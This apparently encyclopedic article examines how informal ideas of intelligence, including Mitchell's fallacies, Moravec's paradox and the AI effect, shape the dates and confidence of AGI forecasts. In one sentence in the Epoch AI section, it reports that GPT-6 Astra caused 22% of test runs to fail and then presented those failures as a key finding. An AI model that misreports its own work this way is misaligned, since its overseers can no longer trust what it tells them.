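# Informal conceptions of intelligence and confidence in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

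## What is a confident forecast of artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. People have tried to forecast its arrival since the early decades of AI research, and governments, investors and AI companies now make plans that depend on when it will arrive. A forecaster has to judge how much of intelligence machines still lack, and so needs some idea of what intelligence is. Few forecasters write that idea down. Most rely on an informal conception of intelligence, which is a working sense of what intelligence consists of and what counts as evidence of it, without an explicit definition or theory.

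A person's informal conception of intelligence could affect both the date they forecast for AGI and how confident they are in it. Forecasters have expected AGI too soon in some periods and underestimated AI in others, so neither an early date nor a late one is cautious by default.

### What counts as AGI

People who forecast AGI are often forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy research organization RAND, collects eight definitions in current use. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the four researchers checked it.) One of the best known is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. The charter's definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how much "most"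 is. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey of experts, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who build forecasting models, use a stricter definition: a system that equals or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Automating every occupation is harder still, because it includes physical jobs.

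A typical worker is easier to match than the best specialist in each field, so the choice between them alone can move a forecast date by years. The choice of tasks also matters, because a system might do most paid office work and still fail at mental tasks that nobody pays for. Another might have the full mental range of an educated adult and still be unable to work as a nurse because it has no body. Such differences can move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

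Some definitions are based on AI's effects rather than the tasks it can do. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which some forecasters define more precisely as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Other definitions depend on whether a system can set and pursue its own goals, whether it can automate AI research, or how it scores across the abilities that psychologists test in people.

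Forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

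Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has to settle each question, so its AGI questions need criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues think such narrower criteria probably make forecasting platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader wording. In early 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was about 2033, on criteria that are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI.

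### A timeline is a spread of probability

Forecasters call a prediction of AGI's arrival a timeline. Properly stated, a timeline is a probability distribution over years, and a single date such as "2030" only summarizes it. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree about the probability that AGI will arrive by almost any other date.

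Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, use the same definition of AGI and both give 2030 as their median. A's 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2033, and B's runs from 2027 to 2060. An 80% interval normally leaves 10% of the probability on each side. If each year means the end of that year, A gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2033, while B gives 10% by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2060.

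A and B disagree about how likely AGI is to exist by the end of 2033, though someone who heard only "2030" from both would think they agreed. A puts the probability at 90%. B's figure depends on how B spreads the 40% that lies between 2030 and 2060. If B spreads it evenly, each year gets about 1.3 percentage points, and the figure is 54%. B might well put more weight on the earlier years, which would raise it. So if 2034 began without AGI, A would be surprised but B hardly would. A government that trusted A could concentrate its preparations on the next seven years, while one that trusted B would also need plans for the 2040s and 2050s.

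B's interval extends from three years before the median to thirty years after it. This asymmetry is natural for an event that has not happened yet, because its date must be later than the present but has no upper limit. The last tenth of B's probability can also include the possibility that AGI never arrives.

### Overconfidence in early and late dates

Confidence here means how concentrated a forecaster's probability distribution is. A forecaster who is more confident than another is right to be if they have very good evidence. Overconfidence means being surer than the evidence warrants.

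That can happen with a late date as easily as with an early one. Suppose a third forecaster, C, has a median of 2080 and an 80% interval from 2060 to 2120. C is 90% sure that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2060, though C may sound modest because the interval is 60 years wide, almost twice the width of B's. If C spreads the other 10% evenly over the years from 2027 to 2060, only about 2% falls before the end of 2033, so C is surer that AGI will not arrive by then than A is that it will. Width in years is therefore a poor guide to confidence when forecasts centre on different dates, and it helps to look at which dates each forecaster has nearly ruled out.

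Researchers check for overconfidence by measuring calibration, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls a hundred events 80% likely, about eighty of them should happen. The forecaster was overconfident if only sixty happen and underconfident if ninety-five do. Likewise, over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true answer about eight times in ten.

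Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. For this reason forecasting researchers often use a score that also depends on how well a person tells likely events from unlikely ones. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

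(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Over a series of questions, the forecaster's score is the average.

On the question of AGI by the end of 2033, the three forecasters would score as follows.

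| Forecaster | 80% interval | Stated chance of AGI by end of 2033 | Score if it arrives by then | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028–2033 | 90% | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| B | 2027–2060 | 54% | (0.54 − 1)² = 0.21 | (0.54 − 0)² = 0.29 |
| C | 2060–2120 | 2% | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 | (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 |

A and C could each score very well or very badly, while B can do neither. If the true chance of AGI by 2033 is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, so the best expected score comes from stating p = q, which makes that term zero. Forecasters therefore can't expect to gain by claiming to be more or less sure than they are. Of the three, the forecast closest to q has the best expected score, which is A's if q is above 72%, C's if it is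 below 28%, and B's if it is in between.

Under any one definition, AGI can first arrive only once. A single result cannot show whether a forecaster was well calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated one misses about one in five of their 80% intervals. As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, so evidence of calibration has to come from questions that have already been resolved. Metaculus users have a good record on such questions, mostly short-term ones, but that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

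### Implicit theories of intelligence

In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (1985) used the term "implicit theories" for the unwritten ideas that people use to judge intelligence. He contrasted them with explicit theories, which scientists build from data on how people perform mental tasks, or at least test against such data. An implicit theory already exists in someone's head, and researchers discover it by asking. Psychologists have implicit theories too, and Sternberg thought that their explicit theories grow partly out of them. An expert in a subject may therefore still hold the informal conception of it.

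Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein published the classic study of informal conceptions of intelligence in 1981. An earlier technical report, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), described three experiments. In the first, researchers asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviors typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, experts and members of the public rated the listed behaviors, for instance on how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. The members of the public also rated their own intelligence and took an IQ test. In the third, members of the public read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent they were.

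The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items which people tend to rate alike. Three groups emerged from the public's ratings:

- practical problem-solving ability, such as reasoning logically, seeing connections among ideas and seeing all sides of a problem;
- verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well;
- social competence, such as accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and showing interest in the world at large.

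*Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers* (Buckley, Hyland and colleagues, 2021) reports that the experts' ratings also formed three groups: verbal intelligence, problem-solving ability and practical intelligence. The experts and the public both included language and problem solving in their picture of an intelligent person, but the experts' third group was practical intelligence, while the public's was getting on with other people.

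Sternberg called the two sets of results "surprisingly similar", but the design may have helped to make them so. By the technical report's account, only members of the public produced the lists, and the experts rated what the public had thought of. An ability that mattered only to experts had little chance of appearing. (Buckley and colleagues describe the experts as listing behaviors as well, which does not fit the report's own summary.)

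The study also found that participants rated the fictitious people by how closely they resembled an ideal, as someone might compare an unfamiliar animal with a robin to decide whether it is a bird. Participants whose descriptions of their own behavior more closely matched the ideal tended to have higher IQ scores. The informal conception therefore has some validity when people judge people, but no one in the study judged a machine.

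Later work shows that the ideal varies with who is asked and how. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 young adults in the United States an open-ended question, "what does being intelligent mean to you?" Respondents mentioned problem solving but emphasized knowledge most. The Irish and Swedish engineering students surveyed by Buckley and colleagues considered conscientiousness and drive part of being an intelligent engineer. Professional opinion has also shifted. In *Human Abilities*, Sternberg and Kaufman compared researchers' definitions of intelligence from 1921 and 1986. Both sets stressed learning and adapting to the environment, but the later one added the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Not all cultures share the Western emphasis on mental speed.

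### From a conception of intelligence to a date

A forecaster's conception of intelligence would affect an AGI forecast through what they count as evidence. For example, a system might write excellent essays and prove hard theorems but be unable to keep a small shop running for a month. A person who thinks of intelligence as reasoning, knowledge and fluent language will see most of it already present in the system. Someone who gives as much weight to practical sense and dealing with other people will watch the same demonstrations and see impressive skills but a large gap. Each then estimates a date from the size of the gap they see and a guess about the speed of progress.

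The width of the forecast depends on how sure the person is about what present methods lack. A's narrow interval would suit someone who believes that these methods contain everything essential and need only a few more years of improvement. C's late dates would suit someone equally sure that an essential ingredient is missing and that nobody knows how to supply it. B's interval would suit someone who gives about even odds that AGI is a few years off or that something is missing which could take decades to find. On this account, A and C are both certain about what intelligence requires, but they reach opposite forecasts.

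People can also arrive at a date in other ways. Some extend a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power, and say little about what intelligence is. Others may adopt their colleagues' usual date, or settle on a date first and adjust their idea of intelligence to fit. Different definitions of AGI also explain part of the disagreement, but apparently not all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that people who share a background, an employer and a body of evidence can give very different timelines even when they agree on the definition. Different conceptions of intelligence could explain this difference, but so could different views about how fast research will go or how long investment will last.

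## Which assumptions about intelligence have misled forecasters?

Forecasters who misjudge what intelligence requires can underestimate or overestimate the gap between present machines and AGI. Most of the errors that critics have named lead to underestimates. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) described four of these errors, which she called fallacies and partly blamed for the field's habit of expecting too much too soon. She wrote a year and a half before ChatGPT, so her examples are old enough to check. Other assumptions have led people to expect too little of machines, and these have become easier to spot as AI has improved.

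### From one skill to general ability

Mitchell's first fallacy is the belief that narrow ability lies on a continuum with general ability. Someone who believes this counts every program that does one thing very well as progress toward AGI, and so forecasts an early date for it. IBM's Deep Blue raised such hopes when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as did IBM's Watson when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but neither machine turned into a general system.

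The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, had remarked that by the same reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but climbing will never cover the rest of the distance, and the monkey's climbing speed doesn't help predict when anyone will land there.

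Large language models are the best reply to Dreyfus's argument. Their basic training task is to predict the next word of a text, which looks about as narrow as chess. Yet as companies built bigger models and trained them on more text, the models also learned to translate, write computer code and answer legal questions, without a separate program for each. People who called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step toward general systems were therefore right in a way that people who said the same of Deep Blue were not. Dreyfus's argument gives no way to tell the two cases apart beforehand. Early success is weak evidence, which is a reason to forecast a wider range of dates, but not necessarily later ones.

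The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that people misjudge AI because they infer broad competence from a single performance. He made the argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) and developed it in a longer essay on bad predictions (Brooks, 2017). People constantly judge each other this way. If a stranger in a foreign city gives good directions, it makes sense to ask the same person how to pay on the bus. Someone who recognizes a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far Frisbees fly and that people don't eat them. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could supply only the caption. Brooks argued that people who hear of such a performance credit the program with everything a human captioner would know.

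Chatbots now accept photographs and can answer Brooks's Frisbee questions. He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had built an operating system that boots on a laptop, starting from an empty folder and coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days (*Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Hindustan Times). Brooks described the programs of his day correctly, but anyone who used that description to forecast the next ten years was badly wrong.

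The warning about inference has held up better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. A person who could solve such problems could usually understand a request too.

### A test on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes an index that places AI models on a single scale by combining their scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems). In autumn 2026, its staff also tested whether leading models could do the staff's own work.

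Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks of the kind Epoch's employees do, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had roughly the information a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no human help. The testers scored the results on the points they would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

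The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this score does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because the points they earned may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

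Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) covers newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points more. None of the six models met the standard for employees. Astra led Fable by 5.5 points on a different benchmark of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

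If ability could be measured on a single scale, two models at the same level should do about equally well at a new job. These two did not, which supports Mitchell's objection to treating narrow successes as progress toward general intelligence. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but a forecaster cannot tell from that rate alone when a model will be able to do a researcher's job. This evidence is thin, because the test covers about a dozen tasks at one small employer, with a single attempt at each, so luck could account for part of the 17 points. The graders may also have been biased, since they were judging possible replacements for themselves.

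The results also don't support the idea that narrow gains lead nowhere. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI completes at least as well as a paid professional did. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best result on the index rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with the earlier Claude Fable 5. Benchmark scores and usefulness at work have both risen over time, but they are too loosely linked for a trend in one to predict well when the other will reach a given level.

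### Human words for what programs do

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that AI researchers were misleading themselves with the names they gave their programs' routines. A programmer who called a routine UNDERSTAND or GOAL was describing what he hoped it would do, but then tended to believe that it did. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested using a name like G0034 instead, to see whether anyone still thought the routine had to do with understanding.

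Mitchell's third fallacy is the same mistake on a larger scale. A forecaster who hears that a program "reads" may conclude that machines now have that ability, and so expect AGI sooner. Mitchell pointed out that researchers also name benchmarks after human abilities, as with the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. When programs began to outscore the people who had taken such tests, typically online workers paid per task, CNN reported in a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

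Many of the programs had found shortcuts. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen wrote pairs of sentences to expose one of them. For instance, a program had to decide whether "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor". Programs that did well on the standard test tended to answer yes, because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

Brooks makes a similar point using AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words into which people pack many meanings. "Learning", for example, covers both getting used to chopsticks and picking up a tune, which probably involve different processes in the brain. When a program does one narrow thing that fits the word, a headline using it can lead readers to assume the program can do everything else the word covers. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a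 report on a workshop at which Mitchell spoke, says she considers analogy natural and even central to intelligence, but thinks people go wrong here by extending the analogy without checking it.

One could argue that passing tests is fair evidence of understanding, because people have no better way to judge each other. A teacher finds out whether a pupil has understood a chapter by asking questions about it. If a program passes every check that would satisfy the teacher, a forecaster who still won't say it understands may underrate it. Mitchell was right in 2021 that the checks were too narrow, but they have since become much broader. One newer benchmark requires a model to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports and calculate with them. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. That is a good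 part of what an employer means by reading, but an employer would not keep an accountant who was that unreliable.

The word "learn" can still mislead forecasters. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test, based on a complex board game, of whether AI systems get better with experience. The first results suggested that they are bad at it. Machine learning produced these systems, but a forecaster who concluded from the name that they learn on the job, as an apprentice does, would have expected AGI too soon.

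### Intelligence without a body

The last of Mitchell's fallacies is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, so that engineers could reproduce it without a body. This encourages forecasters to expect AGI soon by making it look like a hardware problem. If the brain is a computer, they can estimate its capacity and predict when machines will match it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain's connected cells), once reasoned this way about getting machines to understand documents. The brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks of the time had billions, so he judged that machines were a few orders of magnitude short and trusted hardware engineers to make up the difference.

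Mitchell objected that human concepts seem to depend on perception and movement, and that intelligence may be inseparable from emotions and social life. If she is right, engineers have far more to reproduce than one would estimate by counting the brain's connections, and AGI is further off.

Learning whether human thought needs a body would not settle whether machines need one. So far, AI systems without bodies have kept improving. Hinton's expectation about documents has held up well. Disembodied models have even become better at controlling robots. The Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that the model can handle robotics tasks nobody explicitly trained it on, and that it beat most of the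 AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anyone who thought that intelligence must develop from bodily experience would have expected robot control to come before mathematics.

Specialized robots have also improved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts is much easier than plumbing or nursing, so this result falls short of definitions of AGI that include physical jobs.

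### What people find easy and hard

Mitchell's second fallacy is the assumption that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, and likewise for hard tasks. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described almost the reverse in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He suggested that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has been improving them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is a recent ability that people are not very good at. His observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

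The standard example of a misleading assumption is that playing chess well requires general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. On such views, a champion chess program would mean that AGI was close or had already arrived. But Deep Blue won without general intelligence, by examining some 200 million positions a second.

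Driving misled people in the same direction, because most adults can do it while thinking about something else. The forecasts Mitchell cited include a 2015 *Guardian* headline that readers would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and a promise from Nissan's chief executive to have autonomous driving ready by that year. Demonstrations had long encouraged such hopes. Brooks recounts that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometers on a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour. Handling an empty stretch of road was easier than handling the rare events that human drivers deal with by common sense, which took decades more.

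Mitchell was right about those 2020 dates. Driverless cars have slowly arrived since then, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in them in several American cities. But people still drive nearly all of the world's cars, partly because, as Brooks noted, owners keep a car for many years. The forecasters of 2015 were too early by several years about a limited driverless service, and by much more about the end of human driving.

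The paradox also appears in office work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho describes giving AI agents three of his own tasks in February 2026. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours of dull copying. Claude could not reliably copy and paste the text, and ChatGPT managed the main text but invented the footnotes. Ho also found that his own sense of difficulty was a poor guide to which tasks AI would master first. He finds writing an article easier than building an interactive website for an economic model, yet he expected AI to master the website first, with even odds by about late 2027, and the article about a year later.

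Machines have become better at chores of this kind in the months since. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records, and reports that it scored 72.6% on a computer-use benchmark. A forecaster who had treated clicking through menus as a lasting weakness would already have had to change their prediction to an earlier date.

Moravec's paradox is a weak forecasting rule because its familiar examples are not a fair sample. People notice the tasks where humans and machines differ and overlook those that are hard for both, such as predicting the weather two months ahead, or easy for both, such as adding small numbers. Ho offers a more useful guide. He thinks progress on a task depends on how profitable it is and how well it suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, rather than on how hard people find it. Coding and mathematics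 suit this training because companies can automatically check whether code runs or a proof holds, but they have no such test for a good paragraph.

### Mathematics and human insight

The easy/hard assumption can also lead forecasters to expect AGI too late. Research mathematics is among the hardest things people do, so a forecaster who ranks tasks by human difficulty will expect machines to master it late, perhaps last. Many people have also believed that original mathematics requires insight that computers cannot have.

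The physicist Roger Penrose gave this belief its best-known defense in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It implies that for any consistent set of formal rules that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement G that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something that a computer following those rules cannot. Since this holds for any such rules, he concluded that human insight is not computation. If he were right, no amount of progress with ordinary computers would produce a full equal of a human mathematician.

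The usual reply to Penrose is that the mathematician can show only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and the rules can prove that as well. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and people have no general way of knowing this for a complicated system. Alan Turing had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown human minds to be free of such limits.

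In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The result depended partly on human judgement, because Alpöge guided the approach early on. But few people who thought mathematical insight was specifically human would have expected a machine to contribute so much to the proof.

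Forecasters who concluded from Penrose's argument that hard mathematics would stay out of AI's reach drew a conclusion that does not follow, even if the argument were sound. A proof in Lean stays within one set of formal rules, while Gödel's theorem is about statements that those rules cannot prove. Other forecasters relied on their own sense of what is difficult. Forecasters have since been too cautious on questions about mathematics, among other topics.

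A system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis cannot necessarily do everything else. It would be just as easy to assume that it can, which would repeat the mistake about chess. Claude Fable 5.2, released in the same month as the proof, did not meet the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, called the model "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". The second phrase suits a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easier.

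### Meaning built in by hand

An assumption about language also made machines look further off. In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton, whose neural networks were then outside the mainstream of AI. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, as he says most people in the field did, that programmers would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. If so, how soon machines could use language well would depend on how long people took to write down what words mean and what everyone knows. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began such a project, called Cyc, in 1984. His team spent decades entering common-sense facts and rules by hand, but never produced a machine with the common sense of an ordinary adult.

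Wright changed his mind after rereading his old article and watching a 2018 lecture by Hinton. A language model starts with no dictionary. During training, it predicts the next word in a passage an enormous number of times, and each time the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. The model comes to give similar representations to words that appear in similar contexts, because that helps with prediction, and finer shades of meaning develop in the same way. Hinton said in the lecture that such systems contain a great deal of knowledge about language, but that people did not put it there.

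The old assumption was wrong about what machines need in order to use language fluently. Its defenders can still say that a model that has only matched patterns in text does not know what the words refer to. Wright is confident that the models have at least one human ability that nobody designed into them, the ability to work out what another person is thinking. He cites a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski in which GPT-3 correctly answered 40% of classic test questions on this ability and GPT-4 answered 95%. Brooks's warning applies here because psychologists designed these questions for children. A child who passes them can usually also follow a playground quarrel, but the same score from a program is weaker evidence of any wider skill.

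The story also shows that a correct idea may not help much in predicting dates. Hinton was right in 1983 about where the ability would come from, but Wright doubts that even Hinton saw then how far the approach would go. Someone who fully accepted Hinton's idea in 1983 could as easily have expected fluent machines by 1995 as by 2023.

### Lists of what machines will never do

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Someone who believes that machines can't do such things, and that AGI requires them, will predict that AGI will arrive very late or never, and will usually be quite sure of it.

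Turing thought people believed machines had to be narrow and inflexible because they generalized carelessly from the machines they had seen. They had seen thousands, nearly all built for one purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He added that many of these limits came from the very small memories of the machines of his time.

Machines can now do several of the things on Turing's list of what people said they would never do. Chatbots use words properly and make plenty of mistakes, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was something really new. Machines still seem weak at learning from experience, judging by the board-game test. Enjoying strawberries and cream is different, because it depends on whether the machine feels anything, and nobody knows how to test that from the outside. Turing suspected that many of the claims on the list were really about consciousness. Most definitions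 of AGI mention only what a system can do, so a forecaster who uses one of those can ignore whether the machine enjoys anything.

People still draw up such lists. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, objects to the claim that AI will only ever do a certain set of things, since systems keep gaining abilities that no one had considered in advance. More careful lists cover only what AI cannot do yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes one from Brooks, who wrote that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists, drivers worldwide or physical workers with machines. Almost two years later, people still work in all these occupations. But Brooks gave no year for "on the verge", so nobody can say when he would have been wrong. His claim about coding also looks much less secure now that a model can write an operating system in eight days.

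### The AI effect

When a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence, people often decide that the task never required it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now known as the AI effect, in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. To people who think this way, AGI never seems to get closer, because each success removes a task from their definition of intelligence.

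In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. This was the honest conclusion, though it could also have been an excuse, since the machine had shown that an enormous search could replace whatever human players do. Continuing to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence would have been a worse mistake, and in 1997 it would have led him to predict an early date for AGI.

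A critic can therefore accuse almost anyone who changes their mind in this way of moving the goalposts, sometimes unfairly. It helps to ask whether the person has a reason besides the machine's success. One recent example involves OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real jobs. Hundreds of professionals worked on it, and its designers meant it to show how near AI was to doing paid work. Within months of the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 had matched the industry experts, and Ho concluded that the benchmark was a poor guide to automation. His separate reason was that the economic effects of AI were still small, and the results on his own three tasks were then consistent with that doubt. He also defined success in advance as output good enough for him to use, and gave dates and probabilities for it, so if AI agents can do all three tasks in 2029, he will not be able to deny that the tasks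 were a test.

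## How do ordinary people judge what AI can do?

The mistaken assumptions described so far come mostly from writing by researchers, philosophers and journalists. Since 2023, several experiments have looked for similar assumptions among the public. Participants typically see how an AI did on some questions and estimate how it will do on others. Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the results are evidence about how people reason, not about what current AI can do.

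### One ability or several

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers in the United States answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with each set covering art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After every set, participants estimated their own score and that of another contestant, who was a person for some participants and an AI system for others. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human contestants, so a real difference in performance could not explain a difference in the estimates.

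A third of the participants never learned any scores. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves and the other person only 0.8 points above. The rest saw the true scores after each set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then much more slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the better AI contestants about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

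The researchers also wanted to know whether participants thought of a contestant's ability as one thing or several. They used item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. It assumes that each test taker has a hidden ability *a*, that each set of questions has a hidden difficulty *d*, and that the score depends on *a* − *d*. With enough scores, both can be estimated, so a person who gets nine right on a hard set is rated as more able than one who gets nine right on an easy set. Kelly and colleagues applied the method to the scores participants guessed, to estimate the abilities they believed the contestants had.

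A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the guesses better than a model with a single ability, so participants noticed strengths and weaknesses. But even after seeing an AI's scores, they expected its four abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, when in fact the correlations were similar for AI systems and people. For example, after one round of feedback on the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low.

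Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It is a milder form of the belief that narrow and general ability lie on one scale. It is reasonable to expect some correlation in people, since those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but these participants expected a stronger correlation in machines. Part of the reason may be that someone who knows nothing about an AI's strengths has no grounds for guessing 10 on cities and 5 on art. This explanation is weaker for participants who had seen the scores, though the experiment covered only four trivia topics.

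### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude about a model from a single answer. They defined the "human generalization function", written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), as the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x′*. For instance, a person might think that a model that can answer college physics questions can also do elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

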